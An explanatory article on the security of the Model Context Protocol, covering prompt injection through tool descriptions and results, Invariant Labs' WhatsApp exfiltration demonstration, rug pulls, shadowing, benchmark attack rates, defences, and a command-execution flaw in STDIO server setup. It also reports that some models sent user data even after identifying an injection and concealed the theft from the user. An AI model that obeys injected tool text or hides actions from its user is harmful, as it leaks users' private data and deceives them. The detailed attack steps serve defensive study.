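# The security of the Model Context Protocol and of tools that AI models call

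## How the Model Context Protocol lets a model act

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. It lets a chat program or code editor offer a language model functions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or changing a file, and the model can request any of them during a conversation. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in the spring of 2025, and it has since become the common way to give a model tools.

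Much of the security trouble with MCP comes from letting the model choose which function to call and what arguments to pass. The model bases these choices on everything in its context, including text that neither the user nor the application's developer wrote. An attacker who can get a few sentences into that text may be able to steer what the application does next with the user's files and accounts.

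### One connector instead of hundreds

On its own, a language model only produces text. For it to do anything else, a program around the model has to treat part of that text as a request and carry it out. OpenAI gave developers a way to do this in 2023, called function calling, but each connector worked with only one vendor's products. Anthropic complained in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Ten AI applications and 50 services need up to 500 connectors if each pair gets its own. If they all use a common protocol, they need only 60 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service.

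David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, the Anthropic engineers who created MCP, took part of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar problem for code editors and programming languages. The first release let the Claude Desktop application talk to servers on the same computer, and remote servers came later. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other products. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for developers, Jaiswal (2026) attributes much of the protocol's later redesign to its having been designed for a single application talking to a local process.

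In December 2025, Anthropic gave ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source projects. MCP is one of the Agentic AI Foundation's founding projects, along with goose, an open-source AI agent, and AGENTS.md, a format for instruction files that coding agents read (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). More than 2,500 people had contributed to MCP by its second anniversary, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

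The Model Context Protocol project names each version of its specification after the date of the last change that breaks compatibility with older software. The first of the five versions so far dates from November 2024, and the next three are 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18 and 2025-11-25. The current version, 2026-07-28, made the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

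MCP's use is easier to measure in downloads than in people. The maintainers distribute software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for building hosts and servers. In the announcement of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion SDK downloads a month, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a lower monthly figure of over 400 million, after a fourfold rise that year. By late November Anthropic was claiming more than 700 million, though Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* cautioned that the number had not been independently verified. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a market guide updated monthly, gives a tally of similar size from two public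 package registries, about 656 million downloads in the thirty days to mid-November 2026.

None of these figures counts users, since an automated build that runs forty times a day may download the same kit forty times. Tool calls better show what models do through MCP, though the published numbers are less complete. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk by Soria Parra, puts calls through Claude at more than 1.2 billion a month in early 2026. Calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

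### Hosts, clients and servers

The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a chat app or a code editor. It runs the model and controls what the model may do. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools and data to a host through the protocol. Many MCP servers are small programs that run on the user's own laptop rather than in a data centre. The *MCP client* is the part of the host that keeps the connection to one server, and a host creates one client for each server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a server for the local file system.

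A *tool* is a function that a server runs on request, such as querying a database, sending a message or fetching a forecast. A *resource* is data, such as the contents of a file or the layout of a database, that the host can fetch and add to the model's input. Servers can also offer *prompts*, which are reusable templates for working with a model.

The client and server exchange messages in one of two ways. With the *STDIO transport*, the host starts the server as a local process and communicates with it over standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. The server normally runs with the user's permissions. With the *HTTP transport*, the host sends web requests to a server that is usually on someone else's computer. The host can then identify the user with an *access token*, a credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. Both transports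 use JSON-RPC, a convention for writing function calls and their results as structured text.

### A weather forecast, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks whether to pack an umbrella for Lisbon. The *Architecture overview* describes the steps involved, also using a weather tool as an example.

The client first sends the server a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes. The server in this example has one tool, `get_forecast`. The model receives a *tool description* stating that the tool returns the forecast for a city on a given day. The schema has two arguments, the city and the day.

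The host adds this entry to the model's *context*, all the text the model uses to generate its next words. The context also contains the user's question, the host's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the tool definitions from every other connected server. Hosts with many servers may leave out most tool definitions until the model needs them, to save space.

The model then writes a request for `get_forecast`, with Lisbon and a date filled in, instead of an answer. At this point, nothing has happened outside the model.

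The host reads the request and decides what to do with it. It may check the arguments against the schema, look up whether the user has already approved this tool, or show the user a dialog. If the host lets the request through, the client sends the server a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {
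      "city": "Lisbon",
      "day": "2026-12-03"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "demo-host",
        "version": "2.3"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This is a *tool call*. The model chose the `name` and the `arguments`. The host's software added the rest: an `id` for matching the reply to the request and, under `_meta`, the protocol version and some details about the client. The message has no field for the user's consent, so the server cannot tell whether a person read and approved the arguments or the host passed them on unseen.

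The server runs the function, perhaps by querying a forecasting service with its own key, and sends back a line of text such as "rain from midday, 14 degrees". The host adds that line to the context and the model writes again, this time answering the user. It could instead have written another tool call, and in a long job, such as fixing a bug in a program, the loop may repeat dozens of times before the user sees a final answer.

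An attacker cares about two things on this route: where other people's text reaches the model, and where the software uses somebody's authority.

| Step | Outside text that enters the context | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks for the list of tools | None yet | For a local server, the user's: the host has already started a program on the user's machine |
| The host adds the tools to the context | Names, descriptions and argument definitions, all from the server's supplier | None |
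| The model writes a tool call | None | None, since the call is still only text |
| The host checks the call or asks the user | None | The host's power to let the call through |
| The server runs the function | None | The user's rights on a local machine, or the rights behind an access token or key on a remote service |
| The result returns to the context | Whatever the server sends back, including text by third parties | None |

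The last row covers more than forecasts. A mail server returns messages from anyone who knows the user's address, and a server for a public bug tracker returns reports from anyone with an account. Either server can deliver an attacker's text to the model, even if the server is not malicious and works correctly.

Each server has its own client, which keeps the connections apart. This offers limited protection because the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model, and the results end up in the same conversation. A sentence in the weather server's reply therefore sits in the same context as the description of the tool that sends the user's email.

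### Why data can act as instructions

A programmer can display a weather forecast without AI by writing one line of code that calls the weather service and another that displays the reply. If the reply contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the program just displays the instruction, because its code determines what it does next and the reply is not part of that code.

Programmers sometimes fail to keep data separate from commands. In SQL injection, the classic example, text from a web form ends up inside a database command and changes what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as part of the command.

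A language model receives the host's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it computes each next token from all of them. Hosts mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a line in a tool result. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency from its training examples, which well-chosen wording can overcome. Nobody has a separate mechanism that enforces the boundaries between the parts. *Prompt injection* is text in material the model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

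Training models to disregard all guidance in a server's text would make MCP work badly, because in normal use the model is supposed to act on such text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification's page on tools, recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself. For example, if a server replies that the departure date must be in the future, the model can pick another date and call again. The page also advises servers that keep a shopping basket between calls to state the basket's lifetime in the tool description, where the model will see it when deciding whether to create one. The model therefore has to judge which of a server's remarks are useful guidance and which go beyond the server's role, and an attacker can write text to exploit that judgement.

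Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a more direct way for servers to guide the model. Alongside its tools, a server can now supply *skills*, which are written instructions that Claude loads when it needs them for a particular job. Diario TI noted that the announcement did not explain how anyone reviews these instructions.

The host can become what computer security has long called a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The user has allowed the host to read and send mail. The sender of a malicious email has no such permission, but may not need it if the email can influence the model's next tool call.

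### Approval prompts and allow-lists

The host passes the model's request to the server, and the usual safeguard at that point is the *approval prompt*, a dialog in which the host asks the user to allow an action before the server carries it out.

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), said that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking a tool. In their overview of the specification, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal meaning only in capitals, and the "must" in the consent rule is in lower case. The *Tools* page does use capitals, but with the weaker verb: a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. In the *Architecture overview*, the sample code for handling a tool call finds the right client,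 sends the call and stores the result, with no approval step. The code is only a sketch, but a developer who copied it would have a working host that runs tools without asking the user for approval.

How well a confirmation prompt protects the user also depends on what it shows. *Tools* recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice if they contain private data. The user can't do this if the prompt shows only the tool's name. Users who are prompted every minute also stop reading the prompts.

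Hosts therefore usually offer an *allow-list*, a list of commands or tools that the host runs without asking the user. Users often add an entry by clicking a button marked "always allow" when they approve a call. Depending on how the host matches entries, approving one harmless call this way may also approve every later call of the same tool, with arguments the user never sees. The risk is small for `get_forecast` but large for a tool that runs commands on the user's computer.

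Servers can use *annotations* to describe a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data, and so indicate which tools are safe to run without asking the user. The specification says clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible because a dishonest server can label its tools however it likes. Another feature, *elicitation*, lets a server pause a call to ask the user for a confirmation or a missing detail. Diario TI reports that Anthropic presents it as a check for actions such as spending money or deleting data. It can catch a model's mistake, but it also depends on an honest server, since a malicious one can leave the question out.

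Researchers often call an attack that gets past all of this without the victim's help *zero-click*. The term means that the attack needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product, but people who disclose attacks apply it unevenly because "ordinary use" can cover many actions. For example, a victim might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, which loads an attacker's message into the context. The victim has clicked on nothing suspicious, but an attack that depends on such a request is easier to avoid than one that works while the victim is asleep. Either kind may be called zero-click, so readers can't tell from the label alone which one a disclosure describes.

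### Three questions for every case

The attacks on MCP hosts and servers differ a good deal in technique, and three questions make them easier to compare:

- Who supplied the input? It may be the user, the supplier of a server, or a stranger whose text an honest server passed on.
- Which step turned the input into an action? Usually the model writes a tool call and the host forwards it, but in some cases a program acts on a setting or a web request and no model takes part.
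- What consent did the software ask for, and did the prompt show what was about to happen?

In the Lisbon forecast example, the user typed the question, and the weather server's supplier provided the tool's description and the reply. The question became an action when the host forwarded the model's call. The host asked for permission once, showing the city and date, unless `get_forecast` was already on the allow-list.

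## Tool descriptions that give the model orders

The supplier of the weather server in the Lisbon example wrote an honest description of `get_forecast`, but the protocol would have let them add an order for the model. The host would have put that order into the context with the rest of the description. *Tool poisoning* is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or parameter definitions. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. A week later, the company published a follow-up describing an attack on WhatsApp messages.

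### The WhatsApp demonstration

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user has connected two servers to Cursor, an AI code editor. One is an honest server that lets the model list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages from the user's account. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a single tool, which returns a random fact of the day. The researchers played the attacker themselves, so this was a demonstration with no real victims. The attack has five steps:

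1. The user installs the fact server and starts it. The server returns a harmless one-line description, and the user approves the tool.
2. The next time the server starts, it returns a different description for the same tool. Some hosts showed users the description at installation, but they did not notify anyone of later changes, so the old approval still counts.
3. The host puts the new description into the context. It contains rules for using the *other* server's tool for sending messages. The model is supposed to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's, add the results of any earlier chat listing to the message, and keep this from the user. The attacker gives a technical-sounding reason, that the number is a relay and messages will fail without it.
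4. The user, who has already had the model list recent chats, asks it to send somebody a greeting. The model writes a call to the WhatsApp sending tool, with the attacker's number and the longer text.
5. The host shows an approval prompt, the user approves, and the honest server sends the message.

Before anything happened, the user saw a prompt that named a tool they trusted and appeared to contain the message "Hi". A long run of spaces pushed the rest of the message far to the right, and Cursor's dialog had no visible scrollbar. The recipient was also wrong, but the dialog showed only a phone number, and few people who pick recipients from a contact list would notice the mistake.

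The fact-of-the-day tool never ran, so no prompt mentioned it. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the message left through the user's own account in the normal way. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped either, since the server only had to supply text.

Invariant Labs describes the loss as the user's entire chat history, "when in context". The qualification matters because the poisoned description contained an instruction to supply the results of an earlier listing, which gives the attacker what the model has already fetched in that conversation.

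### Poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing

The WhatsApp attack combines techniques that also work separately.

The simplest attack is to poison the description from the start. In its first experiment with Cursor, Invariant Labs used a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third, text argument. The description contained an instruction to fill this argument with the contents of two files: Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes their credentials, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The model did so and hid it behind an explanation of arithmetic. The developer Simon Willison wrote a version in which the server's code forwards the stolen text to an outside address before returning the sum, so the user still gets the correct answer.

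In a *rug pull*, the attacker changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, so anyone who inspects the server beforehand finds nothing. The attacker can also show the malicious description for only a few hours, or only to selected users, which makes the attack hard to trace. Package registries have long had the same problem with harmless packages whose authors later add malicious code.

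*Shadowing* means that one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs tested this with a legitimate email server and the adding tool, whose new description contained a rule that all email must go to a certain address. Cursor's agent then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the change was visible only in the arguments of the call. The attack works whenever the malicious server is connected, even if the adding tool is never used.

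Shadowing is possible because the tool descriptions of all connected servers share one context. A description is free text, and no protocol field restricts it to its own tool. If the fact server's description includes a rule about WhatsApp, that rule is in the model's context every time the model decides whether to send a WhatsApp message.

Such a rule can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which the tool description contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user types a certain phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only in valuable conversations, such as text in the format of an API key.

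These were all demonstrations, and there is little evidence of use in real attacks. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites community reports of poisoned descriptions in two public server registries, Smithery and Glama. A poisoned entry doesn't mean that anyone installed the server or lost data.

### Counting successful attacks

Three groups have measured how well tool poisoning works, and each counts an attack as successful at a different stage between the tool description and the resulting damage.

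In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to help write poisoned tools for each server, then checked the poisoned tools by hand. In each test, the model received the server's real tools, one poisoned description and an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a call to one of the *legitimate* tools that would do what the attacker wanted, regardless of what would have happened next.

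The average success rate was 36.5% over 20 model settings, which covered 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it's less stealthy, though it's hardly safe. The size of the benchmark is unclear, because they report 1,348 cases but the three attack types in their table add up to 1,497.

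In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report testing four attacks in November 2025 on seven finished hosts (which they call clients): Claude Desktop, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow. One attack copied the adding tool. The others used a tool that claimed priority over all others so that it could log the user's activity, a bank-balance tool that produced a phishing link, and an order to download and run a script. They graded each combination of attack and host as safe, partial or unsafe instead of calculating a rate. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 were partial and 5 were unsafe. Four of the unsafe ones were on Cursor.

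From this, Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, which implies that the same model should be safe in one product and unsafe in another. But they did not use the same model throughout. Cursor ran with its default mix of models, while several of the better performers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that the hosts that blocked the file theft did so because the model refused. The download test is weak evidence about poisoning too, since Cursor and Cline ran the script only "when explicitly instructed". The grades are best read as a record of how these versions behaved in late 2025, and even that record is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues write that no attacks succeeded against Claude Desktop, but their table gives it a "partial" for logging.

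Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, let the models' tool calls execute. They tested eleven frameworks (code libraries for building AI agents) and, for comparison, OpenAI's plain programming interface. In July 2026, they ran all 9,720 combinations of these twelve setups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Each run included a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server acted as the attacker's computer and logged everything it received.

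An attack counted as successful if a request reached the attacker's computer, or if the agent sent a tool call that contained that computer's address or the secret, or that read a planted file. By this definition, 2,113 runs were successful attacks, or 22.9% of the runs with a verdict. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's computer in 255 of them. In another 487, the agent contacted the computer without delivering the secret, and in the remaining 1,371 it only sent the tool call.

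Most of the cases in this last group look like near misses only because of how the test was set up. In 1,067 cases the call went to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to record the call and send nothing on. A real attacker running that server would already have received whatever the call contained.

The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check of tool descriptions in any framework's code. Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios, and AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completes the outgoing call that the attack needs. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. The researchers suspect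 that this bypasses safety training based on the usual format.

The success rates from these studies are useful for comparing models within one study, but they can't be compared across studies because the attack texts, tasks and rules for success were all different. For example, the attack on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70.9% of its tests in MCPTox and 3.6% of its runs in the framework study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes its task without an attack, so a model that is bad at calling tools could look resistant.

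### Descriptions, parameter definitions and results

A server can put text in front of the model in three main places. The model reads the tool description while planning, the parameter definitions while filling in the arguments, and the result after the call. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the frameworks pass all three to the model without checking them.

An attack text written for one of these places may fail in another. Wang and colleagues took injections from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The moved injections succeeded 0.1% of the time on a small Qwen model with reasoning on, compared with 41.8% for the team's own texts. They suggest that the model attends to a tool result because it is the newest thing in the context, whereas a description is one entry in a long list. An attacker who puts an order in a description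 therefore has to specify when it applies and give a plausible reason for it.

Invariant Labs, by contrast, found it harder to attack through tool results than through tool descriptions. In an added experiment, the attacker installs no server and just sends the victim a WhatsApp message, which the legitimate server returns when the model lists chats. The original text failed there, and the researchers had to rewrite it to look like part of the server's reply before the attack leaked the user's contacts. They guess that training has taught models to give tool results less authority than descriptions.

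In MCPTox, attacks that changed a tool call succeeded more often than attacks that added one. Poisoned descriptions that told the model to change an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The WhatsApp attack was of this kind. Descriptions that told the model to call an additional tool during a related task succeeded 26.7% of the time.

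The framework study has the newest figures, but they don't show which of the three places is the most dangerous. Of its 45 scenarios, 26 use the description, and the class that Shaikh and Montaruli label tool poisoning succeeded in 27.2% of 5,359 runs. The highest rate, 51.9%, was for the class they call parameter binding. That class has only 208 runs, and one scenario can produce up to 216 (twelve configurations times 18 models), so the rate comes from a single scenario. The 13.9% rate for shadowing also comes from a single scenario. Their table has no separate row for rug pulls or for tool results.

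The wording of an order in a tool description strongly affects how often it succeeds. Orders in Chinese or German disguised as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the tool poisoning class as a whole.

### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues report that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their better instruction-following. There is some sense in this. A weak model may overlook a rule buried in a tool description, or fail to carry it out. Their best evidence is the Qwen3 family, which they tested in four sizes (in billions of parameters) and with reasoning on and off:

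| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made each of these models 22 to 35 percentage points more vulnerable. The effect of size is much less clear. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32B model did worse than the 8B, but the 14B did better than both, and the largest did better than the 32B. Two of the four models they name with rates above 60% were GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, the small versions in their families.

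The 2026 results contradict the claim as a general rule. In the framework study, attacks succeeded in 12.5% of runs against Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.9% against the newer Sonnet 5, 1.5% against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, a year earlier, every model refused in less than 3% of cases.

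Mistral's models showed the opposite trend. The rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Large 3, and was 34.3% for the much smaller Ministral 14B. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest rate, 49.7%. Greater capability evidently doesn't make a model safe from tool poisoning or necessarily make it more vulnerable.

Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference comes from how much each developer invests in safety training. That's plausible, but they did not measure it. They also acknowledge that the difference could come from training data, since their scenarios are based on published attacks and the newer models may have seen similar ones. If so, a new kind of attack would succeed more often than these rates suggest.

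Fable 5's low rate excludes runs that a content filter ended before the model produced any output; the researchers left these out. Only ten attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still sent the data, so a warning in the model's output doesn't prove that the attack failed.

### Showing, pinning, signing and scanning

Invariant Labs proposed that hosts show users the full tool description and clearly mark the parts meant for the model. A user who reads it would then see a crude order to steal a key. But a user with several servers connected may have dozens of descriptions to read, and a well-written poisoned description looks like a routine technical rule. Showing the description only at installation also doesn't protect against a rug pull, in which the server changes the description later.

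Showing the complete *call* would probably help more, though only if people read it. If Cursor's dialog had wrapped the long WhatsApp message onto new lines, the stolen chats would have been on the screen. Hosts had not fixed this by November 2025. Huang and colleagues rated only Cline's display of arguments as high, and Claude Desktop still made users scroll sideways to see long values.

*Pinning* guards against rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description and parameter definitions. The host recomputes the hash whenever the server supplies its tools again. If even one character has changed, the hashes won't match, and the host can block the tool or ask for approval again. The host has to keep the hash between sessions because a server can change its description when it restarts, as the fact server did.

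This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at step 2, unless the user also approved the new version. It can't help when the description was malicious from the start. Honest suppliers also update their descriptions, and if each update triggers a prompt, users will learn to click it away.

With *signing*, the supplier adds a cryptographic signature to the definition, and the host checks that the signature is the supplier's and that nobody has altered the text since. Shen and colleagues recommend signing because MCP has no mandatory check of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. A signature protects users of an honest server if someone tampers with its definitions on the way, but a malicious supplier can also sign a poisoned description. Both the framework study and the client comparison recommend pinning or signing, but neither tested them.

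Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that runs when the host registers a tool and looks for typical patterns of instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from ordinary public servers, mostly because they recommended another tool from the same server, which is normal and useful. Some of the 25 attacks it missed were not in the description, while others used a foreign language, invisible characters or the tone of a company policy.

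Because the scanner's code is public, an attacker can rewrite a description until it passes. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a system by Li and colleagues that generates poisoned descriptions automatically and reached a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection. Scanning takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but it mainly catches careless attackers. Invariant Labs also proposed stricter limits on what data can pass from one server to another, which wouldn't depend on recognising the attack.

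Researchers and developers also disagree about who should prevent these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that "host-side review of tool calls" protects against rug pulls, but that review failed in the WhatsApp demonstration. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, answered that its library is supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft argued that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes such servers as trusted.

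Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a local server without a sandbox. That server runs with the user's permissions and can read the SSH key directly, so an attacker who controls it has little need to trick a model into doing so. The argument is much weaker for a remote server, because its code runs on someone else's computer and cannot directly open the user's files or WhatsApp account. A poisoned description gives the attacker a way to reach both, through the model and the tools of other servers that the user had good reason to trust.

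## The command that starts a local server: the OX Security disclosure

The host starts a local server by running the program named in a setting. An attacker who controls that setting can make the host run a program of their choice, without a poisoned description or a malicious server.

In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that a number of web products built on MCP let their users fill in this setting, and that some let anyone on the internet do so. Its overview of the findings, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, reports that the researchers ran their own commands on six live services. These were demonstrations, most of which did not involve a language model. OX Security blamed the design of MCP, while Anthropic told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

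### Run first, check afterwards

To connect to a local server, a host starts it using a configuration supplied by the user or the host's developer. The configuration contains the name of a program, called the command, and the arguments to pass to it, for example `python` and `weather_server.py`. Optional fields set the working folder and the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts.

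The client then launches the program and connects to its standard input and output. The Model Context Protocol's specification of the STDIO transport has rules for formatting messages, cancelling requests and shutting down, but none about which programs a client may launch. The security company Cantina quotes the launch code from the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. Both SDKs take the command and arguments from the configuration and use them to start a process.

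The client sends its first MCP message only after the program has started. In the current version, this is usually a request called `server/discover`. If a client that also supports older servers gets an error or waits a long time without a reply, it assumes the server is old and tries the older opening message instead. By the time the client gives up, the program has been running for a while.

This short Python script does the same thing in simplified form, without the SDK:

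```python
import subprocess

command = "python"
arguments = ["-c", "open('note.txt', 'w').write('The command ran.')"]

server = subprocess.Popen(
    [command, *arguments],
    stdin=subprocess.PIPE,
    stdout=subprocess.PIPE,
    text=True,
)

request = '{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "server/discover"}\n'
reply, _ = server.communicate(request)

if not reply:
    print("Connection failed: not an MCP server")
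```

The "server" here is a one-line program that writes a note to a file and exits. The script correctly prints that the connection failed, but the folder now contains `note.txt`. An attacker who could choose the command would therefore get it to run despite the error. The specification also recommends that clients restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so a client that strictly followed this recommendation could run such a command more than once.

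Security databases classify these flaws as command injection, which is slightly misleading. In the classic form, a program passes text to a shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands, and the attacker adds special characters to make the shell run a second command. This wouldn't work on the TypeScript SDK, which doesn't use a shell, but the attacker doesn't need it to. The field exists to name a program, so the attacker can name a different one.

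### What the new process can reach

The process normally has the user's permissions, and the SDKs don't restrict its access to files or the network. It can therefore open the user's source code and SSH keys and connect to the internet and to other machines on the local network.

The Python and TypeScript SDKs don't pass most of the host's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys, to the server. Model Context Protocol's reference for the Python SDK documents a function that returns only the variables considered safe to inherit. The TypeScript SDK works the same way, and a copy of its code in Glama's *Codebase MCP* shows the list for macOS and Linux: `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. A key in the host's environment therefore doesn't reach the server unless the configuration passes it on.

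This protects less than it seems to, because many people keep the same keys in files in their home folder, which the process can read. On Linux, the process can usually also read the environment variables of the user's other programs, including the host that started it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't limit which files, network addresses and processes the server can reach. Under the policy, a malicious server that runs code is not a vulnerability in the SDK, because starting a server means running code. Anyone who wants a server to have fewer permissions than the host must enforce that themselves.

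The Model Context Protocol's security best practices are stricter about setup. A client that offers one-click installation of local servers MUST first show the exact command, warn that it will run code on the user's system, and get the user's explicit approval. The client SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox, but this is not required.

### A settings page on somebody else's server

The approval rule makes sense on a laptop, where the person who approves the command usually owns the machine. In a web product, the command runs on the operator's server, under the product's account and often with access to other customers' data. An approval dialog doesn't protect the server if the person filling in the form is the attacker, because they will approve their own command.

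OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the technical account of the disclosure, describes how user input starts a process. A user opens the settings page for MCP servers and enters a command and arguments, often as a block of JSON. The application passes both to `StdioServerParameters`, the SDK's structure for launching a server, and the SDK starts the process. Letting users add any MCP server over STDIO therefore lets them run any program on the application's server, which few web developers would knowingly allow.

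According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, anyone could reach that box without logging in on Fay, a framework for digital avatars, and on Langchain-Chatchat, a chat application. Bisheng, a platform for AI applications, required a login, but anyone could register. On Langchain-Chatchat, the attacker's command ran only when an agent next became active.

GPT Researcher is a research assistant that people often run on their own computers. Even then, if the victim opened a web page an attacker had prepared, the page could trigger a command on the machine running the assistant.

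#### Letta's missing menu entry

Letta is a platform for building agents that remember earlier conversations. Its interface let users connect to MCP servers only over the web, but OX Security found in the source code that Letta's server also accepted STDIO. The researchers logged in, pressed the button for testing a connection, and intercepted the request. They changed the transport type to STDIO, added a command and sent the request on, and Letta's production server ran the command.

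OX Security's overview describes the same flaw in DocsGPT, a tool for asking questions about documents, as a man-in-the-middle attack. That term normally means intercepting someone else's traffic, which is hard. Here the attackers edit their own request, which any user can do with free tools. Removing an option from a web page doesn't remove it from the server. Letta didn't offer STDIO to these users, so its server could have refused it without removing any feature they were offered.

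#### Flowise and LiteLLM: lists of permitted programs

The developers of Flowise, a tool for assembling AI workflows, had tried to guard against the danger by accepting only certain commands, such as `python`, `npm` and `npx`, and removing special characters. OX Security bypassed these checks in one step by using `npx` to run a forbidden command. Many people use `npx` to start MCP servers because it downloads and runs JavaScript packages, but it can also run an arbitrary command supplied in its arguments. The same approach worked on Upsonic, a framework for building agents.

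Restricting which programs can start an MCP server achieves little if the attacker can still choose the arguments. Any useful list of allowed programs has to include some that run other people's code, such as Python, which runs whatever script it receives, and Docker, which starts whatever container the arguments specify.

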